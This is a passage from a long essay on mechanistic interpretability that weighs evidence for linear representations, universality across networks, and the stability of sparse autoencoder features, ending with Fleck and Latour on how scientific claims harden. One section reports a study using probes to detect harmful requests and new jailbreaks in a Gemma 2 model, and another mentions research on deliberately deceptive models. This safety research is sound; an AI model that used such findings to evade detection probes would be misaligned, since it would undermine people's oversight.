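Othello-GPT suggests a partial solution. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was powerful enough that it might have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. But the same kind of probe did hardly better than a linear one on an untrained network, so its success on the trained network must have come mostly from what the network had learned. Comparisons like this can't settle how much complexity to allow in general, but they can show when a particular nonlinear map is computing the answer itself.

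### Which form have researchers tested?

Experiments have supported the weak form of linearity, which says that some concepts are represented linearly. Researchers found directions in LLaMA-2, Othello-GPT and Claude 3 Sonnet that tracked a concept and changed the related behavior. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can't be falsified, since anyone can say that a concept that failed the test wasn't one of the "some". That is true of the general claim, but each experiment tested a specific concept that could have failed, and the part-whole relation did fail.

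The strong form is false as a claim about all networks, because onion representations are a counterexample. As a claim that all features in language models are one-dimensional, it is in doubt, though the best counterexample is weaker than it once was. The version Olah considered most important, that language model features add and scale, has only been partly tested. It fits the spoke-like representations of weekdays and many steering results, but few researchers have looked for features that would violate it, and the dilemma makes such features hard to recognize.

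Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. But a substantial share of the work they reviewed used the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools, which doesn't test whether the hypothesis is true.

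## Do different networks learn the same features?

Two networks could represent every concept as a direction and still have no concept in common, so the evidence for linearity doesn't establish universality. Researchers use "universality" for at least three claims. One is that two networks have similar geometry, meaning they place the same inputs close together or far apart. Another is that they have matching features, so that a neuron or direction in one has a counterpart in the other. A third is that they have matching circuits, so that both compute something by the same steps.

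| Claim | Usual measure | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | A similarity index, calculated over a set of inputs | Whether any individual feature matches |
| Matching features | Correlation between the activations of two neurons or directions | Whether both respond for the same reason |
| Matching circuits | Comparison of weights and of the effects of interventions | Whether other circuits match too |

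Two networks can represent inputs with the same geometry even when their individual neurons respond to different things. For example, rotating all of a layer's activations preserves the distances between them but can change what every neuron responds to.

Correlated neurons can also detect different things. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 50 show other furry things. If Olah and colleagues' dog-body detector activated on the 100 and their fur detector on all 150, the correlation between the two would be 0.79. Researchers could tell them apart with a photograph of a fur rug, but they would have to think of including one.

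### Images and their captions

The best-known claim about geometry comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and looked at which items each model placed close together. For each item $i$, they found the $k = 10$ nearest neighbors in model A and in model B, and measured the overlap:

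$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$

Unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$, or 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one vision model and one language model, which means that their lists of ten neighbors shared 1.35 items on average. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher, and took this as evidence of convergence.

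*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. With few samples, some similarity indices give unrelated models a positive score, which rises with the models' width. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

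To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their images. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is an index that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. After the correction, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

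That comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbor score is local and also ignores exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into a single tree, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This agreement also rose with the models' ability, and it weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match. They concluded that models converge on relations between inputs at large scales as well as small ones. But at least half the links in such a tree connect an input to its nearest neighbor, so the measure is still partly local.

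A more serious problem is that the collection is small. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so the test is coarse. If the collection has only a few cars, a car's nearest neighbors will include other cars in both models because nothing else is closer. With millions of items, the nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose in a vision model and a caption about the same make in a language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on larger collections, so size alone doesn't eliminate agreement. The image-text score also held steady when the neighborhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection.

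Koepke and colleagues then checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. Recent models that scored higher on reasoning benchmarks were no closer to the vision models, but the trend partly continued on HellaSwag, one of the tests that Huh and colleagues used.

Vision and language models represent broad categories similarly, but there is little evidence that they are converging on one detailed representation. The closer similarity between two language models matters more for interpretability, but it doesn't show that a researcher who finds a feature in one will also find it in the other.

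### Neurons that recur

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues compared neurons' activations across separately trained networks, using correlations to look for individual neurons that recur. According to a later study of language models, they found that the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. That is, a small group of neurons in one network carried the same information as a group in another, but the two groups divided it up differently.

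In that later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues chose favorable conditions, comparing five copies of GPT-2 with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated each neuron in one copy with every neuron in each of the others and kept the best match. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, to measure how well a neuron matches arbitrary directions, and subtracted this baseline from the original correlation. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5.

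Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. One activated after a comma, another in medical texts, and a third made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050. A neuron with a good match in one copy usually had one in all the others, so the copies do seem to share a small set of neurons.

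This result counts strongly against the idea that networks learn the same neurons, though Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. It counts less against the idea that they learn the same features. One copy may use a single neuron where another uses several narrower ones, none of which would correlate well with the single neuron. The result is also compatible with the recent finding that most neurons are readable, because two networks could consist entirely of readable neurons and still divide concepts differently.

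A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that the share of universal neurons grew during training, from under 5% after 100,000 steps to nearly 6% after 300,000. It also reported that removing these neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means about 94% of the neurons hardly matter. That is hard to reconcile with inneratom-ai's measurements, in which even the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 38% of its neurons on each token, so the claim needs replication.

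Feature directions may match across networks even when individual neurons don't. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, and reports supporting data from a toy transformer and Pythia 70M. This is a natural proposal for the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning. But a match can be trivial, because any ten directions at right angles can be rotated onto any other ten at right angles, whatever they represent. A match is informative only if a rotation fitted on some features or inputs also works on others, or if the features are not all at right angles and the angles between them also agree across networks.

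Researchers also need to show that shared features come from training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained vision models with untrained versions of 79 architectures. The untrained networks shared some structure, presumably because they all processed the same images, but it differed strongly from the structure the trained networks shared. This is good evidence that training leads vision models to similar representations.

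For language models, the obvious next step is to match SAE entries instead of neurons, but even SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds disagree. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of entries that matched across seeds ranged from 92% for a small dictionary to 55% for a large one. A mismatch between two networks' dictionaries could therefore come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

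### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks with matching features can even use them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found networks that used similar building blocks in different algorithms, whereas Chughtai and colleagues' small networks all used one general algorithm with varying building blocks.

The task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 7 + 9 = 4. The networks placed the numbers around circles. On a 12-hour clock, the number $a$ would sit at the angle $\theta_a = 30a$ degrees. A network that uses the "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

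$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$

The "pizza" algorithm starts by averaging the two points. The horizontal coordinate of their midpoint is

$\frac{\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right) \cos\left(\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\right)$

and the vertical one is the same with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the center at half the summed angle. For 1 + 3, it is at 60 degrees. For 7 + 9, which has the same answer, it is at 240 degrees, on the same line but on the other side of the center. The network can get the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, whichever side it falls.

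The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm doesn't. In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint's distance from the center depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. It is 0.87 for 1 and 3, but zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on the clock, so this circle carries no information about their sum. The network has to use other circles, with different spacing, to add such pairs. Researchers can distinguish the algorithms by checking whether the signal fades for numbers that are far apart on the circle, but would miss the difference if they only compared the circles. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm.

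These are toy networks, and evidence from larger ones is more favorable to universality, though it covers few circuits. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) makes the most detailed comparison. It found these detectors in four image networks, always about a third of the way through. In InceptionV1, the weights leading into each detector connect it to one group of neurons for fine detail and another for coarse patterns. Each group excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other. The detectors in the other three networks are built the same way. This is stronger evidence than matching activations alone, but it concerns a single circuit in an early layer.

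The best-known components that recur across language models are induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and "Harry" appears again, they raise the score of "Potter". Olah noted in 2023 that their formation can cause a visible bump in a model's training curve, so researchers can look for that bump in many models. However, finding the same kind of head in two models doesn't show that the rest of each model uses it the same way.

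At a larger scale, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of one small model by measuring how its parts respond to different patterns in text. It reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in the overall structure and some differences between seeds. The researchers studied only one seed closely and don't know what causes the differences.

### From image networks to the mouse brain

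Artificial image networks may learn similar features because they have a lot in common, including their training data and much of their design. Brains have much less in common with these networks, so in 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested a more demanding test. If researchers discovered a previously unknown feature in artificial networks and then found it in a brain, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

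A possible confirmation came from mice, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026; first posted as a preprint in 2023). The researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. They trained an artificial network to predict the neurons' responses and used it to design 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all activate it strongly. When the same mice saw these images, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image; the network had predicted 85%.

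The images showed that many neurons divide their part of the visual field in two. They respond to a fixed pattern in one part and to any piece of a certain texture in the other. About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. The researchers also made artificial scenes in which striped patterns filled an object and its background. Nearly all the neurons preferred images that contained the object's boundary. Of these, 39% preferred a boundary where only the fineness of the stripes changed, and another 38% preferred one where both fineness and orientation changed.

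This partly meets the prediction. As predicted, researchers described the detectors in artificial networks first, and they had already named them as a candidate. The mouse neurons also seem to do a similar job, helping to separate an object from its background. But they are defined by the split between a fixed and a flexible part, and about a quarter of them don't show the difference in detail. The experiments with striped scenes also used the predictive network in place of the mice. That network predicted real responses well, but it is an artificial vision network, so it is less than ideal for showing that brains and artificial networks are alike.

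The researchers' claim became more modest between preprint and publication. In the abstract of a 2025 version of the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that the parallel suggests "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract doesn't mention artificial networks' features, and in the discussion they say only that the property "may be a common feature" of both. A more direct test would be to show mouse neurons and high-low frequency detectors the same synthetic images, varying the angle and the difference in detail, and compare the responses.

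In the study of 162 vision models, the more widely a model's representations were shared, the better they predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area that helps to recognize objects (correlation 0.74). Untrained networks showed no such relationship. Even so, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which is optimistic about universality, describes the extent of the match between artificial and biological networks as controversial.

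### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Universality matters in practice because most published experiments use small or open models, such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, while the most capable models belong to companies that don't release their weights. Olah hoped that each universal feature would provide "a stable foothold in the future models we study". Some kinds of results carry over to other models better than others.

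Interpretability methods depend least on universality. Researchers used SAEs to find interpretable features in a one-layer model and later in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they had to train a new dictionary for the larger model and interpret it from scratch. Findings about a general mechanism, such as an induction head, apply to larger models only if those models have the same circuit. A catalog of particular features depends most on universality, because it is useful for other models only if they have the same features.

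The existing tests provide little evidence about whether models of different sizes learn the same features. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the random seed because they considered it the smallest possible change, and they expected the similarity they found to be a rough upper bound for models that differ more. Features can also change in importance as models grow. For example, a neuron for French text mattered much less in a larger model. Even if a large model had every feature of a small one, it could also have features the small one lacks, and behaviors that only the most capable models show may depend on those.

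On the scale used for the other conjectures, the three claims deserve different grades:

| Claim | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | Tested | Broad categories match between images and text, but fine detail mostly doesn't. Models of the same kind agree more closely |
| Matching features | Tested for neurons across random seeds, partly tested for directions | A few percent of neurons recur in small language models |
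| Matching circuits | Partly tested | Some circuits recur in image and language models, but toy networks can solve one task with different algorithms |

The strong form of universality has failed in small networks, while the weak form has good support. For frontier models, both conclusions rest mostly on work with smaller models, at least in public research. Companies could test them fairly easily by looking for published features and circuits in their own largest models, since checking for a known mechanism usually takes less work than discovering one.

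## Which assumptions came in without being stated?

Superposition, linearity and universality had names, so researchers could argue about them. Research with SAEs also depended on assumptions that few papers stated, which came with Elhage and colleagues' goal of ruling out dangerous behaviors by listing every feature in a model. Such a list works as a safety check only if everything the model computes goes through features, there is one correct list, and training an SAE with a sparsity penalty finds it. The features that people can label must also be units that the network uses, and people must be able to understand the network.

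### Does everything a network computes go through features?

In 2024 Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak feature hypothesis from a strong one. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) summarizes his argument that researchers have evidence only for the weak form, in which some features are directions. The strong hypothesis goes further than strong linearity because it also requires every direction to represent a simple concept that people can understand in isolation. Few researchers defended it outright, but anyone who plans to make a model safe by listing its features assumes it.

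A network could satisfy strong linearity and still violate the strong feature hypothesis. For example, it might repeat a step several times and track the number of repetitions along one direction. That count is a variable in the computation but not a property of the input, so the texts that activate the direction might have nothing obvious in common. A network could also follow a rule without representing it anywhere. A chess program has to obey the rule for how knights move, but it may do so through many small circuits, none of which represents the rule. A complete list of the program's features would then omit the rule.

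The nearest thing to a test is to look at what SAEs fail to reconstruct. Engels and his co-authors started from a finding by researchers at OpenAI. As a dictionary grows, its error falls toward a constant instead of toward zero:

$\text{error}(m) \approx a\,m^{-b} + c$

Here $m$ is the number of entries, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted to the data. If $c$ is above zero, making the dictionary larger will never remove all the error.

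Engels and colleagues took published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and checked how much of the error a linear map could predict from the activation itself. This splits each activation into three parts:

$x = \hat{x} + Bx + e$

The SAE's reconstruction is $\hat{x}$, the linearly predictable error is $Bx$, and $e$ is the rest. The linear map $B$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it consists partly of features that the SAE has not learned yet. But in the middle layers, $e$ stayed about the same size over a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active entries was similar. SAEs trained on $e$ reconstructed their target less accurately than SAEs trained on $Bx$ did, and their entries were less interpretable. Leaving $e$ out also raised the model's loss in proportion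 to the size of $e$.

This could mean that part of the network's activity doesn't consist of sparse features, or that SAEs are imperfect. Engels and colleagues reduced $e$ considerably by predicting it from the SAE outputs of earlier layers, so at least some of it depends on features. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction hurt a model more than a random change of the same size, which also seemed to be a sign of hidden computation. The effect disappeared when other researchers later made the random changes point along the difference between two real activations.

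### Do two dictionaries contain the same features?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they don't split into smaller ones. The paper traces the hope that sparse autoencoders would find such a set to Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's "true features".

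The most direct test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries on one MLP block of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the entries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

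By this standard, 42% of the entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The standard isn't strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had no similar entry.

These figures don't rule out a single true set. Each SAE might learn a different sample of a larger set, and more runs would gradually reveal the rest. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of entries appeared in only one. If every entry had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others. The results look more like a core of features that SAEs learn repeatedly and a long tail that they hardly ever learn twice. The least frequently active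 entries were also the least likely to recur.

The tail may matter less than its size suggests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable entries contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. Those entries also fell into small subspaces that were reproducible. For example, two SAEs might find the same plane but different directions within it. That difference is still a problem for anyone who wants to give each direction a meaning.

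Some of the instability comes from training on too little data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With one kind of SAE, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller token counts, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well while its features are still changing.

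Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An added entry carries information the smaller SAE lacked if it lowers that SAE's error, and duplicates something already there if it raises the error. Larger SAEs for GPT-2 had entries of both kinds. For example, an SAE with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE with 768 entries.

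To test whether entries are atomic, the same team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the correct entry from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 itself represents Einstein by combining them.

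The best evidence for a stable set of features comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which used two language models that turn a whole text into one vector (embedding models). About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation in the data, the figure was at most 15%.

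| What differed between the SAEs | Model | Entries that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Random seed | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| 50 million or 500 million training tokens | Gemma 2 2B | 29% |
| Dictionary size, from 4,096 upward | Two embedding models | About 70% in every larger size |
| Training text | Two embedding models | 26–59% |

The criteria for a match also differed, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But every figure is well below 100% and higher than one would expect if SAEs chose directions arbitrarily.

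### What does the sparsity penalty reward?

In the layer with three features in two dimensions, the sparsity penalty favored the right directions, but an example from Leask and colleagues shows that it can also favor the wrong ones.

Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes, each along its own direction. A dictionary with six entries describes a blue square with two of them. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), the state is (1, 1) and the total strength is 2. A dictionary with nine entries could have one for every combination. A "blue square" entry along (0.71, 0.71) gives the same state at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the state perfectly, but the nine-entry one has fewer active entries and a lower sparsity penalty. An SAE with enough entries will therefore tend to learn compounds that the network doesn't use.

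*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* includes a theorem about when this can't happen. The theorem assumes that the state is exactly a sum of feature directions, that at most $K$ features are active at once, and that their strengths can be recovered from the state. It also assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs and that the strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, every other exact dictionary sometimes needs at least $K$ active entries, and any smaller one sometimes needs at least $2K$. No other exact dictionary of the same size can represent every state with at most $K$ active entries.

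The colored shapes break these conditions because nothing is both red and blue, and the strengths are always 1. If the strengths varied, a single "blue square" entry could not describe something that was strongly square and only faintly blue. The theorem is therefore compatible with Leask and colleagues, and it shows which facts about real features would decide the matter. The theorem also assumes strong linearity, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* concedes that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the premise.

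The sparsity setting also affects which features researchers find. In the same experiments, an SAE with 512 entries had one for words starting with "a", which was active on 96% of the words starting with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 entries, "ab" had its own entry, and the closest match for "a" was active on only 24% of those words. In much larger SAEs, an entry for "a" words as a whole returned. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active entries as the largest, the drop disappeared. Some of the splitting reported in earlier work may therefore have come from too strict a sparsity setting.

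Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, a direct test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover them needs artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built data from features they had chosen, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The figure would presumably change with the number of features and how common they are. The result is still a reason for caution about relying on sparsity alone, because the researchers could compare the features the SAEs learned with the true ones.

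### Does a clear label mean that the network uses the entry?

Researchers usually judge SAEs by whether people or language models can describe when each entry is active. This made it easy to treat a describable entry as a unit of the network, though SAEs trained on networks with random weights also produce entries with good descriptions.

Averaging scores across entries makes the problem worse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an imaginary SAE with 131,000 entries, trained on a layer of 4,000 dimensions. Most of the entries would each detect one particular pair of words, and 4,000 unreadable entries would be enough to reconstruct everything else. About 97% of the entries would then have a perfect label but contribute very little to the reconstruction. The team recommends weighting each entry's score by how often that entry is active.

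In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported a test that doesn't depend on labels. They examined whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters. If SAE entries are close to the concepts the model uses, a probe built on a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests.

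| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | Essentially perfect | Essentially perfect |
| One SAE entry | Failed to fit the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE entries | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on new prompts, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

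The implications for features are less clear. "Harmful intent" may not be one of the model's basic concepts, in which case an ideal SAE would have no entry for it. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE may have missed it. Smith and colleagues listed both possibilities and said they had become unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe here. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how useful SAEs are than about what the network's units are.

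SAEs did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the data. An entry for question marks was among the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before training its final probes, so the linear probes benefited from the SAEs too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

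### What Google DeepMind gave up

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) soon overstated the decision that followed. Their essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, opens by saying that Google DeepMind "was deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability", though it later describes the change as one about SAEs. The team's own post says that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". The team planned to move to other interpretability research, comparing models with one another and studying both models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive and models that reason before answering.

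The team wrote that "we are not committing to giving up on SAEs" and expected them to stay useful for investigating unexplained behavior, though it speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It was even more skeptical of the assumption that there is one correct set of features. It thought that current SAEs were far from finding a model's true concepts and that it was unclear whether such concepts exist.

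### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers who agree on a network's units could still disagree about how the network combines them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for a good mechanistic explanation identify only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One way is to check that A or B is on but not both. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either.

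Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small network for parts that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and on average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that implement them. A place counted only if changing an intermediate value there always had the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

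In further experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

XOR has four possible inputs, so an explanation has very few cases to get right. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, which should rule out many rival explanations of its behavior, and the results with several gates also suggest this. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. One possible remedy is to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes.

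### Useful without being unique

The usual defense is that an explanation can be good without being the only one. If two accounts of a network both predict its behavior and show how to change it, a researcher can use either. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

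This defense works for someone looking for an example of deceptive behavior, who needs only one dictionary that reveals it, even if another would have missed it. It is weaker for showing that a model has no dangerous features, because that requires a complete dictionary, and the tests of completeness and stability are direct evidence against having one.

Researchers have also fixed some of the faults. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations from its first few entries alone as well as from the full dictionary, which encourages it to keep broad features even when it learns narrow ones. Smith and colleagues thought this made substantial progress on both missing broad features and compounds like "blue square". They also added a term that penalizes frequently active entries more, because an ordinary penalty on the number of active entries is the same whether ten entries are each active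 on 5% of tokens or one is active on 50% and nine never are. The new term reduced the number of unreadable entries that are active on a large share of tokens, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

These changes build more assumptions into the method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this is unavoidable. An SAE already assumes sparse, linear features, and popular variants that discard weak activations also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. They think researchers who believe they have no theory are the most likely to adopt a wrong one.

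### Can people understand networks at all?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also name an assumption that underlies the whole field. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism states that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize to data they have not seen. They call it a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. Olah and colleagues had already made a similar claim in *Zoom In*.

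The case for optimism is that a network can only generalize by picking up regularities, and regularities allow a shorter description. Random data has none, so a network can only memorize it. But a short description isn't necessarily one that people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the optimistic view. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could condense terabytes of weights into something a person can hold in mind, and argue that if this were possible, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. They also list methods with disappointing results. In 2021, for example, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the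 language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. A DeepMind study of one task in a 70-billion-parameter model took months and only partly explained the behavior. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns across many neurons without tracing circuits.

Weather forecasts rely on physical equations for air and heat, so the weather comparison supports choosing a scale more than it supports rejecting mechanisms. The argument about size is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behavior, which can involve far fewer neurons. The idea that a smaller model could do the same job also isn't absurd, since Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections were critical.

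In a comment below the essay, one reader pointed out that representation engineering makes assumptions of its own, including that concepts are linear. Another reported an experiment on a small Llama model trained on Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 SAE features removed individually, 13 had almost no effect, but some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. This is only a brief comment, but it suggests that researchers can use SAEs to study patterns across many units too.

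The hardest objection to answer is Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that any explanation short enough to understand will leave out rare cases, where the dangers often lie. Their own alternative has the same weakness, because researchers who derive a direction for honesty from a set of examples can also miss cases that aren't in the set.

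## How have working assumptions hardened in other sciences?

Writers on interpretability tended to stop hedging about superposition when they used it to explain something else. In *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935), the Polish physician and bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck described a similar change in medicine.

### From journals to handbooks

Fleck's main example was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. He noticed that researchers write differently in journals and in handbooks. In a journal article, they describe what one laboratory found with one method, and they add reservations. Articles on the same subject often contradict one another, so whoever writes a handbook has to choose among the results and fit them into a system, and leaves out most of the reservations. Researchers then plan new experiments with the handbook in mind, and may attribute a conflicting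 result to a mistake.

A claim can come to be treated as more certain as it moves from journals to handbooks, even without any new experiment. Fleck didn't regard this as misconduct. Researchers who never settled anything would have to argue every point again in every paper.

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar traced the same process sentence by sentence. For *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour spent almost two years observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. He and Woolgar sorted scientists' statements by how heavily qualified they were. The wordings below are invented to illustrate their categories, but they concern a real claim about human cells.

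| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Speculation | Perhaps humans have 48 chromosomes |
| Tentative claim | Our preparations suggest that humans have 48 chromosomes |
| Attributed claim | Painter reported that humans have 48 chromosomes |
| Stated fact | Humans have 48 chromosomes |
| Unspoken assumption | A researcher who counts 46 looks for the missing two |

Anyone who cites a claim can keep its qualifications, drop them or add new ones. On this account, a claim becomes a fact once later authors stop mentioning who found it or how. True and false claims lose their qualifications in the same way, so a missing qualification is evidence of how researchers treat a claim, but only weak evidence of whether it is true.

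### A hypothesis about muscle disease

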